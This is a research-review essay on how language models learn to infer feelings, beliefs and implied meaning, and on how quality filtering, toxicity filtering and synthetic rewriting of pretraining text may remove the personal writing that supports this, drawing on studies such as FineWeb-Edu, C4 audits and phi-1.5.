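Social reading means working out from text what people feel, believe, intend or imply. It requires recognising unstated emotions and keeping track of what each person knows, which psychologists call theory of mind. It also requires understanding sarcasm and indirect requests, and knowing the social norms that make a remark ordinary or rude.

A single short exchange can involve all of these. Suppose a landlord writes to Helen, a tenant who has been waiting for a boiler repair, "Engineer came Tuesday, so you should be nice and warm by now!" Helen replies, "How lovely. Has anyone told the boiler?" On a literal reading, she is pleased and wants to know whether anyone has spoken to the boiler. A good reader sees that the landlord believes the repair is done while Helen knows it isn't, that "How lovely" is sarcastic, and that her question is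 a request to send someone. Tenants tend to be polite to the person who controls their housing, so the sarcasm suggests that Helen is very angry.

The same words could mean something else from another writer. If Jodie answered good news with "How lovely!!", she would probably mean it. A neutral rewrite of Helen's reply, such as "The boiler is still not working", would keep the facts and the landlord's mistaken belief but lose the anger. Some social reading skills may therefore depend much more than others on personal traces in the writing.

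*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that language models use some of the same internal mechanisms for theory of mind and for understanding implied meaning. If so, a change to the training text that weakens one ability could also weaken the other.

### Early tests and altered stories

Psychologists usually test theory of mind with a false-belief task. In the original 1983 version, a boy called Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard, and she moves it to a green one while he is out. The child taking the test has to say where Maxi will look when he comes home. None of the 3- and 4-year-olds correctly chose the blue cupboard, but 86% of the oldest group did, as Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) recount in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*.

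The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 tasks of this kind and suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in them spontaneously. Tomer Ullman and, separately, Natalie Shapira and colleagues then made small changes to such stories, and models failed questions they had previously answered correctly. A model could have learned the usual answer from the many descriptions of this test in its training text, in which case it might answer "the blue cupboard" even if Maxi had watched the move through a window.

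Strachan and colleagues (2024) responded to such doubts by giving a wider set of tests to language models and 1,907 people. According to the summary in *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*, GPT-4 did at least as well as people on irony, hints, false beliefs and stories about things like lies and bluffs. It did worse than people only at recognising a faux pas, a remark that unintentionally hurts someone.

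### How well newer models track beliefs

Two studies from 2026 used 192 false-belief passages designed to detect models that have only learned the usual plot. In half of the passages, the character sees the object move, so the right answer is its new location. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open models. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. The average model scored 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in model size, so these results probably understate what the much larger commercial models can do.

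Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that a single verb could change the answer. The table shows the accuracy of the largest OLMo 2 model (32 billion parameters) at the end of pretraining.

| What the character saw | "X goes to get the book from the …" | "X thinks the book is in the …" |
|---|---|---|
| Did not see the move | 83% | 98% |
| Saw the move | 75% | 35% |

The word "thinks" made the model more likely to give the old location, whether or not the character had seen the move. This makes sense because English speakers tend to write "she thinks" when a belief may be wrong and "she knows" when it is right. Trott and colleagues found the same bias in people, within the range of sizes they found in models. But people responded more strongly than any of the models to what the character had seen.

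Models can evidently learn something about beliefs from ordinary word choice, such as the difference between "thinks" and "knows". But English speakers in general make this distinction, and a rewriter who changed everyone's style would probably keep it.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested whether models can act on what someone else knows. Two copies of a model each receive a job and the same four words, and must choose the same word without communicating. Suppose one is a nurse, the other is a gardener, and the words are "syringe", "rake", "gloves" and "time". If each knows the other's job, "gloves" is the best choice because it suits both. If only the nurse knows the other's job, both should choose "rake", since the gardener has no reason to think of nursing. If neither knows, they should choose "time", which has nothing to do with either job.

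Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's job. It did poorly when neither player did, unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models, which were smaller, made the expected choice in only about 20 to 30% of games where one player knew the other's job. The study used only ten sets of words and did not compare the models with people.

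### Emotions, norms and implied meaning

Models from 2024 already did better than people on written tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

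Models are also good at predicting social norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared models' estimates with 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate various behaviours are in various places, such as crying on a bus. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average rating than any individual's ratings, and GPT-5 did better than 97.8% of the people. The comparison favours the models, because the researchers asked them to estimate the average but asked people for their own opinions.

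Different models also tended to make the same odd mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 9, GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0, while people rated it at 7.7. It rated reading in church at 2.7, while people rated it at 6.4. Perhaps people rarely write about behaviour that nobody would object to, which would leave models with little evidence about it.

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models on 46 kinds of multiple-choice question. The best, including GPT-5.1, scored above 80% overall. Most models scored between 80% and 95% on emotions, desires and non-literal language. But on questions about what another person can perceive, the median score was only about 20%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among the four options. Either the models share a systematic error or some of these questions are flawed. The study reports no separate human score. GPT-5.1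 also helped write the questions, and experts revised or dropped many on which it disagreed with human annotators, which may have made the test easier for it.

Irony is harder for small models than other kinds of implied meaning. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), small models with a plain prompt scored 0.78 to 0.80 on indirect speech but only 0.40 to 0.55 on irony. The irony scores rose to 0.55–0.73 when the prompt included the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of how people convey more than they literally say. The plain-prompt scores therefore understated the models' ability to understand irony.

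### Which documents teach social reading

There is little direct evidence that models learn about people from forums, personal blogs and novels, though it seems natural that they would. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) suggests a future experiment to test which kinds of pretraining text improve theory of mind. Most of the available results come from Social IQa, a set of 38,000 multiple-choice questions introduced in *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019). One question asks why Jordan leaned towards Tracy to tell her a secret, and the correct answer is that Jordan didn't want anyone else to hear. Each question has three options, so guessing would give a score of about 33%.

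In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages by topic and format, then trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on different selections from the same crawl. Two selections used quality filters. Others used topic mixes chosen to improve scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, or HellaSwag, a test of predicting how everyday situations continue.

| Selection | Share of text about social life | Social IQa score |
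|---|---|---|
| No further selection | 4.8% | 49.9% |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 1.3% | 47.9% |
| DCLM-fasttext filter | 4.4% | 50.7% |
| Topics to suit MMLU | 0.1% | 48.8% |
| Topics to suit HellaSwag | 6.1% | 47.6% |

The results for the two filters fit the natural expectation that more personal and social text helps. FineWeb-Edu roughly halved the share of comment sections, while DCLM-fasttext raised it by half and nearly tripled the share of creative writing, and the model trained on the DCLM-fasttext selection scored 2.8 points higher. The topic mixes showed the opposite, with the model trained on almost no text about social life scoring higher than the one trained on the most. All the scores are within about three points of one another, and Wettig and colleagues give only one score per selection, so much of the variation could be chance.

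Other results are just as hard to reconcile with a simple link to personal writing. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a collection of openly licensed text that contains few personal blogs. A model trained on two trillion tokens of it did especially well on Social IQa compared with models of similar size and training budget. *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) reports how a trained model performed after it was made to unlearn one source at a time. Its Social IQa score was 43.3% after it unlearned books and 41.4% after it unlearned code written in C. C code is unlikely to teach a model more about people than books do, so differences of this size probably reflect noise or side effects of the unlearning.

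The clearest evidence about fiction comes from BERT, a small older model that learns by filling in hidden words. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) compared a version trained on Wikipedia alone with one trained on Wikipedia and about 7,000 novels. Adding the novels significantly affected how the model generated characters. But generating a plausible character is very different from understanding what a real person feels. Novels also differ from Wikipedia in both subject matter and style, so the comparison can't show which caused the effect.

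Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 needed at least 25 times as much text to do better than chance on false-belief tasks as it needed to master basic grammar. A model can evidently learn grammar without learning to track beliefs, so a developer who checked only that a model trained on rewritten text was fluent could miss a loss in its ability to infer what people think and feel.

### Social skills from synthetic text

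The strongest evidence that language models don't need human quirks in their training text comes from small models trained on machine-written text. For *TinyStories* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote stories using the vocabulary of a 3- or 4-year-old. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters trained on these stories learned to write coherent ones and showed some ability to reason. GPT-4 graded the models' stories, so this is better evidence of coherent writing than of insight into people.

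Microsoft's phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, provides a more direct test. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained it mainly on synthetic textbook-style text, and the only human-written part was code. It scored 52.6% on Social IQa, compared with 41.4% for a version trained on filtered web text and code, and 48.0% for Llama 2 7B, which is about five times larger. A version trained on both synthetic and web text scored 53.0%, so adding human writing made almost no difference.

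This result shows that a model can reach this score without reading any ordinary person's posts, but it doesn't mean that human traces are harmful. The researchers chose 20,000 topics for the synthetic text and aimed some of it at common sense and theory of mind, whereas nobody wrote the web pages to teach those subjects. The synthetic text also included exercises with answers, which may have prepared the model for this kind of test.

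The generator learned about people from human text, and the researchers put samples of web pages in its prompts to make its output more varied. The phi models therefore can't show that social reading could develop if no model had ever learned from human writing. But a developer choosing training data for the next model only needs to know whether that model can learn from the generator's account of people, and it seems that it can, at least for the kind of knowledge that Social IQa tests.

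However, the generator can only pass on what it puts into its text. It can easily state that people lean in to share secrets, but it would have more trouble reproducing the difference between Helen's "How lovely" and Jodie's, because models are poor at imitating ordinary writers. In one sample, phi-1.5 continued a story about a newly self-aware AI with a short lecture that correctly defined theory of mind. But a model can learn such a definition from a textbook and still mistake Helen's reply for gratitude.

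### What clean test questions leave out

Let e be what a writer feels, c the content of a message and s the way the writer put it. The information that the message carries about the feeling then has two parts:

I(e; c, s) = I(e; c) + I(e; s | c)

The first term is what a reader could learn from a neutral summary, and the second is what the writer's own wording adds. Social IQa barely measures the second term, because its questions describe events in short, plain sentences and often state people's motives. A change to the training text could therefore destroy a model's ability to interpret wording without lowering its score on such a test.

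Emotions are much harder to identify in real messages. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled their own posts with emotions from a list of 27 or as neutral. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched these labels with an average F1 of 0.40. Human readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and readers who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28.

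The models' lead is less impressive because it came from choosing more emotions per post. They found 50% of the authors' emotions, compared with 29% for readers from the author's own group, but 38% of the emotions each chose matched the author's. More than half of the posts also included images, so the scores don't measure only how well the models and readers understood text.

The gap between the two groups of readers suggests that familiarity with people like the author helps. The benefit could come from knowing how those people write or how they live, and the study can't separate the two. Telling the models the author's demographic group improved their scores only slightly.

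Sometimes a writer's choice of language carries the implied meaning. *The Register Gap* (2026) points out that in Nigerian public debate, switching from Standard English to Pidgin can be a sign of sarcasm, and that sarcasm tests built from English-only or Western text don't capture this. Translating a post entirely into Standard English would preserve its facts but remove the switch, so a model trained only on such translations couldn't learn what the switch means.

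### What a neutral rewrite would preserve

None of these studies trained matched models on original and neutrally rewritten text, so nobody has measured how much social reading depends on personal traces. Some parts of it probably depend on them more than others. Tracking beliefs mostly requires following who saw or heard what, and a neutral rewrite can keep all of that. Norms are also mostly conveyed by content, since "people stared when he answered his phone at the funeral" conveys the same norm in any style. The phi results support this for everyday social knowledge, but not for tracking beliefs, which Social IQa barely tests.

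Recognising sarcasm and unstated emotion probably depends much more on traces, though a model could learn some of this without them. A novelist might write, "'How lovely,' she said, without looking up," and follow it with a paragraph about how angry the character is. A generator can write such scenes too, and they might teach a model that polite words can hide anger. But the model would learn the signs of anger that novelists and generators portray, which may differ from those in an angry tenant's two-line message.

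Researchers could test this account by comparing two matched models, one trained on the original human-written text and the other on neutral rewrites of it. They would test both models on Social IQa and on messages whose writers had recorded their own feelings. If the account is right, the model trained on rewrites would do about as well as the other on Social IQa but would more often misread the writers' feelings, for example by taking Helen for a satisfied tenant.

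## What filtering the training text removes

A model can't learn how Helen's "How lovely" differs from Jodie's if the developer discards every message like theirs before training. Quality filters discard a lot of such text. Researchers have audited several filters to see whose writing they remove, and a few teams have trained models that differ mainly in how strictly their data were filtered.

### How an educational filter works

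FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of educational web pages, has the best-documented filter. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, made it from FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of web text that had already passed simpler filters. They first told Llama 3 70B to score 460,000 pages for their value in teaching schoolchildren, adding up to five points:

- First point: the page has some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements.
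- Second point: it touches on education but may be disorganised or incoherently written.
- Third point: it is coherent and introduces key concepts from school curricula.
- Fourth point: it resembles a textbook chapter, in a clear and consistent style.
- Fifth point: it is outstanding for teaching children and contains nothing off-topic.

Running such a large model on all of FineWeb would have cost far too much, so the researchers trained a small classifier to copy its scores. An embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers, x. Like a linear probe, the classifier takes a weighted sum of these numbers. It then adds a constant b and keeps the page if the rounded total is at least 3:

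round(w · x + b) ≥ 3

The classifier's selection of pages scoring 3 or more matched Llama's fairly well, with an F1 of 0.82. About 1.3 trillion tokens passed the filter, or 9% of FineWeb. Most of the web scores very low on such a scale. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o gave 52% of random Portuguese pages a 0 and only about 10% a 3 or more.

The recipe is still in use. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) follows it closely for German, and *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the original instructions with only the language added.

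Jodie's complaint to her landlord would almost certainly score 0 or 1. Suppose she fixes the boiler herself and posts: "turns out it just needed the pressure topping up!! theres a little tap underneath, open it til the dial says 1.5 x". This is accurate and useful, but it would still fail because topping up a boiler isn't part of a school curriculum. If she explained photosynthesis in the same voice, the topic would qualify, but her style could still lose her the third point.

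In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) measured how much a page's style affects the scores that classifiers give it. They told a model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores rose in all 26 subject areas. About 6% of the pages failed the usual threshold in their original form but passed after the rewrite. Average scores from two similar NVIDIA classifiers rose more, by 0.43 and 0.41.

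Style therefore affects the score, but a gain of 0.3 on a five-point scale is small. Most personal posts fail because of their subject and would still fail if rewritten formally. Some of the gain may come from changes to the content, since the researchers acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces errors.

### Whose writing the filters remove

The crudest filter is a list of forbidden words. C4, a widely used training dataset, leaves out every page containing a word from a list originally compiled to keep obscenities out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) used a classifier to sort the pages by variety of English and found that the filter removed some varieties far more often than others.

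| Variety of English, according to the classifier | Pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Only 31% of the removed pages belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. In a sample of 50 removed pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

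Deas and colleagues later got a similar result from their own counts. The word list cut the number of C4 documents classified as African American English from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, while the whole collection shrank by about 8%. It also changed the mix of grammar, because sentences without a form of "to be", such as "he running", were the most common dialect feature before filtering and much rarer afterwards. But the classifier used in both audits mislabels a lot of text, and some of the text it labels as African American English is rap lyrics, which often contain blocked words, so the loss of everyday writing in the dialect could be much smaller than 42%.

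Newer filters rely on trained models, and most of them also disfavor African American English. Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on web pages in African American and mainstream English, and 13 gave the African American English pages worse scores. The dialect's share of documents in FineWeb-Edu is about one-thirtieth of its share in FineWeb. Length may explain part of the difference in scores, because the African American English pages were about a third shorter on average.

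In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of length separately from other features. They rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which estimates how likely a page is to come from Wikipedia, books or popular web links rather than a random crawl. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Among opinion pieces on the same topic, doubling the length raised the estimate by 9 percentage points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. Topic had a larger effect, with articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than articles about food.

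Articles from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas also scored higher, but these effects were modest. Articles from an entirely rural county scored about 7 points lower than those from an entirely urban one, and articles from areas with double the house prices scored one point higher. All the school and neighbourhood measures together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

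In the same study, the filter's quality scores had little to do with good writing. Reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same, and Pulitzer-winning plays and poetry scored lower than fan fiction. For essays from an English exam, the score depended far more on the question than on the examiners' grade. Essays about advertising averaged roughly 0.74 on the filter's scale from 0 to 1, while essays about travelling in a group, which tended to describe personal experiences, averaged roughly 0.04.

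In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters and found that all of them kept a larger share of individuals' pages than of organisations', the opposite of what they had expected. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, worked out who ran each site, and applied the filters to another page from it. One set of rules on length, repetition and symbols removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'. Organisations' pages were often short and repetitive, and many only listed products.

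The filters removed pages by some groups of people at much higher rates than others. When Lucy and colleagues simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, the GPT-3-style filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. A filter trained on pages that Wikipedia cites removed 25% of quilters' pages, and one trained on Wikipedia itself removed about 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma" or "mama". One language detection program was 2.4 times as likely to discard pages from eastern Asia as pages from northern Europe, even though all of them were probably in English.

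This study complicates the case against filters but doesn't refute it. People who maintain a website with an "about" page tend to write more carefully than forum posters. Also, none of the ten filters scored pages for educational value, as FineWeb-Edu does, and FineWeb-Edu roughly halved the share of comment sections in tests by Wettig and colleagues.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, audited seven filters on a more recent crawl, from August 2024. They counted the people mentioned in the text rather than the people who wrote it.

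| Filter | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to popular web links | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The figures are the share of mentions that each filter removed, and "postcolonial" covers people from former colonies and some ethnic minorities in Western countries. Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filtering affects women most holds for the word list and the toxicity classifier, but the two quality filters removed more mentions of men and far more text overall. The direction of the bias depends on the filter, so an audit of one filter may not apply to another.

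### Toxic text and the ability to recognise it

Only training experiments can show what a model loses when text is filtered out, because audits just identify the missing text. The best evidence concerns toxic text, meaning insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on groups of people. Some developers also remove dangerous knowledge, such as instructions for making weapons, but that information doesn't depend on who wrote it.

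Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of C4 and the Pile, another large public collection, for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). To filter out toxic text, they removed documents with toxicity scores above one of five thresholds, from 0.95 (mild) to 0.3 (strict). They also tried an inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents. They then gave every model the same extra training on each test task.

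Removing toxic text from the training data made the models produce less of it, but also made them worse at identifying it and at answering questions in most subject areas. Extra training that included labelled examples of toxic and harmless text did not close the gap. The models apparently lacked something from pretraining that a normal amount of training on the task couldn't replace.

A quality filter had nearly the opposite effect, improving performance across the tasks but increasing toxic output. This makes sense because Longpre and colleagues found that more toxic documents tended to score higher for quality. Books were both high in quality and the most toxic source. Developers therefore can't rely on a quality filter to remove abuse, and a toxicity filter may also remove good writing.

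Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic training text might make a finished model less toxic. They trained models with one billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, then repeated the training with added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models at each step.

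Training on more 4chan text steadily improved the models' ability to detect toxicity and also gave them a clearer internal representation of it. The researchers fitted linear probes to each model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, to predict whether people had judged a text toxic. The probes' average accuracy was about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan text than with none. This gain was small, but more heads had unusually high accuracy, and those are the useful ones for controlling a model.

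Without correction, the models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text. Li and colleagues then adjusted the 30 most informative attention heads during writing to steer the output away from toxicity. After this correction, models trained with some 4chan data produced less toxic text than models trained with none, although the benefit shrank when the share of 4chan data grew too large. The researchers explain this with a small artificial experiment, in which networks' representations of rare patterns overlapped more with those of other patterns. If toxicity is rare in training, steering away from it may also disturb unrelated concepts.

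Both studies suggest that a model needs examples of hostility to recognise it well, but neither shows that it needs the quirks of individual writers. Removing a document takes away its content along with its style, so these experiments, unlike D, don't measure dependence on personal traces. A 4chan thread rewritten in polite prose might still teach a model which opinions are hateful, but probably not which spellings and in-jokes signal them. Li and colleagues also added the 4chan text to the C4 text without removing any of it, so their 25% models trained on more data overall.

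### Which test scores rise and which fall

Educational filtering improves scores on school subjects. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb or its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu. The educational text raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a test of school science. Leaked test questions probably don't explain these gains. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found that MMLU shared more long word sequences with FineWeb-Edu than with other collections, but the matches were in background passages rather than answers.

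The drawbacks are easier to see in a more extreme comparison by Niklaus and colleagues. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on FineWeb pages that scored 0 or 1 for educational value, on pages that scored 4 or 5, and on DCLM, a broader web collection with a different quality filter. Guessing on ARC would give about 25% correct answers, so the benchmark scores aren't plain percentages of correct answers.

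| Test | Pages scored 0–1 | Pages scored 4–5 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 3.9 | 17.3 | 15.3 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.0 | 12.2 | 12.8 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 23.9 | 34.5 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 9.5 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 6.3 | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 9.0 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Average of all 12 tests | 8.8 | 11.8 | 13.8 |

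A model trained on the pages that an educational filter would discard did better on HellaSwag and PIQA, the two tests of everyday common sense, and much worse on science. The PIQA gap is small enough to be chance. The HellaSwag gap is more convincing, because Penedo and colleagues found HellaSwag to be one of the least noisy tests. They set their threshold at 3 partly to limit the drop in scores on tests like HellaSwag.

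DCLM did best on both everyday tests and nearly matched the educational pages on science. In tests by Wettig and colleagues, DCLM's filter increased the share of comment sections in the training text, and the model trained on that text also had the best Social IQa score. A filter can therefore raise knowledge scores without lowering everyday ones. DCLM differs from FineWeb in other ways too, so the comment sections may not explain its scores.

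None of these tests involves interpreting a particular person's writing. For that, the most informative result is a table near the end of *The FineWeb Datasets*, which compares how well models trained on each collection predict other kinds of text. It uses perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss L in bits:

perplexity = 2^L

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The last column shows the change in bits of loss per token.

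| Text | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 | +1.22 |
| Tweets in white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 | +0.97 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 | +0.33 |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 | +0.12 |
| Wikipedia | 12.0 | 12.2 | +0.03 |
| Research papers | 32.3 | 23.4 | −0.47 |

The more personal and informal the text, the more the educational filter worsened the model's predictions. Loss on tweets rose by about one bit per token, which means that the model gave each actual token roughly half the probability, on average, that it would have without the filter. The increase was largest for tweets in African American English, but most of it also appeared in the other group of tweets, so the main problem is a lack of informal writing in general.

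Perplexity can't show which abilities a model loses when this text is filtered out. Tweets are full of hashtags, usernames and links, and a model could be bad at predicting these but still detect that the writer is upset. However, predicting people's words and inferring things about them draw on much of the same knowledge. A model that predicts Jodie's kind of writing this poorly has less knowledge to use in inferring where she is from or how she feels.

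### Removing names and personal data

Developers can also remove personal details without changing the rest of a document. For the public release of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues replaced only email addresses and public IP addresses. They left any names and usernames in the extracted text.

Suppose a stricter developer also deleted the username from every post Jodie wrote. The model would still learn her habits from those posts, because knowing them helps it predict her next word, but it would have no name to attach to them. It should therefore become much worse at naming her, while its ability to infer her region or mood would hardly change.

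This is an inference, because none of the studies described here trained matched models with and without names. Staab and colleagues anonymised the comments that a finished model had to interpret, not the model's training data. How often Claude Fable 5.2 identified ICML reviewers was weakly linked to how often their names appeared in an open corpus. This fits the idea that names matter, but it doesn't isolate their effect.

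Deleting names would also leave several ways to identify people. Other users might quote Jodie's posts and reply "thanks Jodie", and her employer might publish a profile that mentions the same unusual hobby. A stalker with samples of her writing could put them in the prompt, and the model would only have to match two styles. Developers are unlikely to delete the names of novelists and scientists, because users expect a model to know who wrote what. The protection would mostly benefit ordinary forum users, who have more reason to want it than people who publish under their own names.

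Deleting usernames from a forum thread removes the record of who is answering whom, which could weaken a model's ability to track what each person knows. Replacing each username with a random label that stays the same within the thread would avoid this. If the label also stayed the same across threads, the model could learn to link everything one person posted, and a single slip that revealed their name would expose all of it.

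Other filters remove some personal data by accident. Longpre and colleagues found a lot of personal data in both low-quality and highly toxic documents, but they found the most in books, which nearly every quality filter keeps.

### Whether better text makes up for the loss

The strongest argument for filtering is that computing power is limited, so every token of forum chatter takes the place of a token that might teach the model more. Results on academic knowledge support this. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on the next best open dataset needed 300 billion to reach about the same score. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, quality filtering improved results even though it left less text to train on.

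On the tests that developers usually run, filtering clearly gains more than it loses. In the comparison by Niklaus and colleagues, training on the high-scoring pages raised the model's ARC score by 13.4 points and lowered its HellaSwag score by 1.4. But neither score would show whether filtering had also made the model worse at recognising sarcasm or a writer's native language.

The argument is also weaker for the largest models, because their developers run out of educational text. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens, and the K2 Team trained on 22 trillion. A developer using only FineWeb-Edu would have to repeat it about 17 times to reach that total. *Repetition over Diversity* favours repeating well-filtered text for German, where good pages are scarcer, but most large developers use looser filters or add synthetic text.

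A developer can train a model on both textbooks and forums. Longpre and colleagues got their best results from models trained on every available source, and they recommend including sources that seem irrelevant to the intended tasks. Li and colleagues found that a moderate amount of 4chan text raised MMLU scores, though those models also trained on more text overall.

A developer training on 22 trillion tokens could set aside 1%, or 220 billion tokens, for lightly filtered personal writing and leave the rest unchanged. Knowledge scores would probably fall very little. It is unknown whether 1% would be enough to preserve the ability to read people, since the smallest share Li and colleagues tried was 5%, and they measured only toxicity and general knowledge.

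## What rewriting or generating the training text removes

A developer can have a model rewrite Jodie's posts instead of discarding them, and training on such rewrites can give good results on ordinary benchmarks. Niklaus and colleagues took web pages that scored 0 or 1 for educational value, which an educational filter would discard, and had a small model turn them into tutorials. A model trained half on these tutorials and half on high-scoring pages averaged 13.0 points over twelve benchmarks, compared with 11.8 for one trained on high-scoring pages alone. Rewriting can therefore recover some of the knowledge that filters discard, but it loses the writers' own wording.

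### One forum post turned into an FAQ

Suppose Prakash describes his broken boiler on a housing forum and Jodie replies:

> same happened to us in jan!! dont bother with the landlord yet hes useless. think its just the pressure?? theres a little tap underneath, open it til the dial says 1.5 then shut it. might be wrong im no expert but it worked on ours. hope the little ones warm enough x

One of the instructions in the same study is to rewrite a document as a list of frequently asked questions. It tells the model to "extract or infer the key questions a reader would have" and to answer them clearly and directly. The result also has to make sense on its own. For Jodie's reply, it might look like this:

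- Why has my boiler stopped working? Low water pressure is a common cause.
- How do I raise the pressure? Open the filling tap beneath the boiler until the gauge reads 1.5 bar, then close it.
- What should tenants do if this doesn't work? Contact the landlord, who should arrange a repair.

| In Jodie's reply | In the FAQ |
|---|---|
| How to raise the pressure, and how far | Kept, with a unit added |
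| The home is rented | Kept, as a clue in the topic |
| "think its just the pressure??", "im no expert" | Gone, and her guess is now a "common cause" |
| Missing apostrophes, "til", double punctuation | Gone |
| The same thing happened to her family in January | Gone |
| Her low opinion of the landlord | Gone, with advice to contact him in its place |
| Her concern for Prakash's child | Gone |

A model trained on the FAQ can learn how to fix a boiler, but not which spelling habits go together or how people sound when they are guessing. The last row may matter most for learning to read people. In the thread, Prakash describes a cold house and Jodie responds to a worry he may never have stated, while the FAQ answers questions that no particular person asked.

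Information theory puts a limit on what any rewriter can preserve. If a is the writer, t the original text and r the rewrite, then

I(a; r) ≤ I(a; t)

as long as the rewriter works only from the text. A rewrite can carry as much information about the writer as the original did, or less, but never more. How much less depends on the instruction and the kind of text. In the tests by Desai and colleagues and by Uluslu and colleagues, paraphrasing removed most of models' accuracy at naming the authors of private peer reviews and at identifying native languages, but little of their accuracy at naming the authors of research papers. Those were tests of finished models, but they also suggest how little some paraphrases could teach a new one.

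Even a milder rewrite can lose some content. In *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, Velasco and Roque (2025) told a model to simplify web text while preserving its content. In one comment, someone thanks another user for a reply that "really helped me feel better the most". The writer had been sitting in the office, upset at not having told a man that his remarks were "out of line". The simplified version keeps the thanks, the regret and the inappropriate remarks, but drops the odd phrase "the most", the office and a second thank-you at the end. It also changes "his comments" to comments by "someone".

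### Higher averages, weaker common sense

In their main experiments, Niklaus and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each, so that the models differed only in their training text. The web pages came from FineWeb and scored 4 or 5 for educational value. Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, rewrote pages of the same kind. The table gives average scores over the twelve benchmarks.

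| Format of the rewrites | Rewrites only | Half rewrites, half web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with solutions | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| FAQs | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

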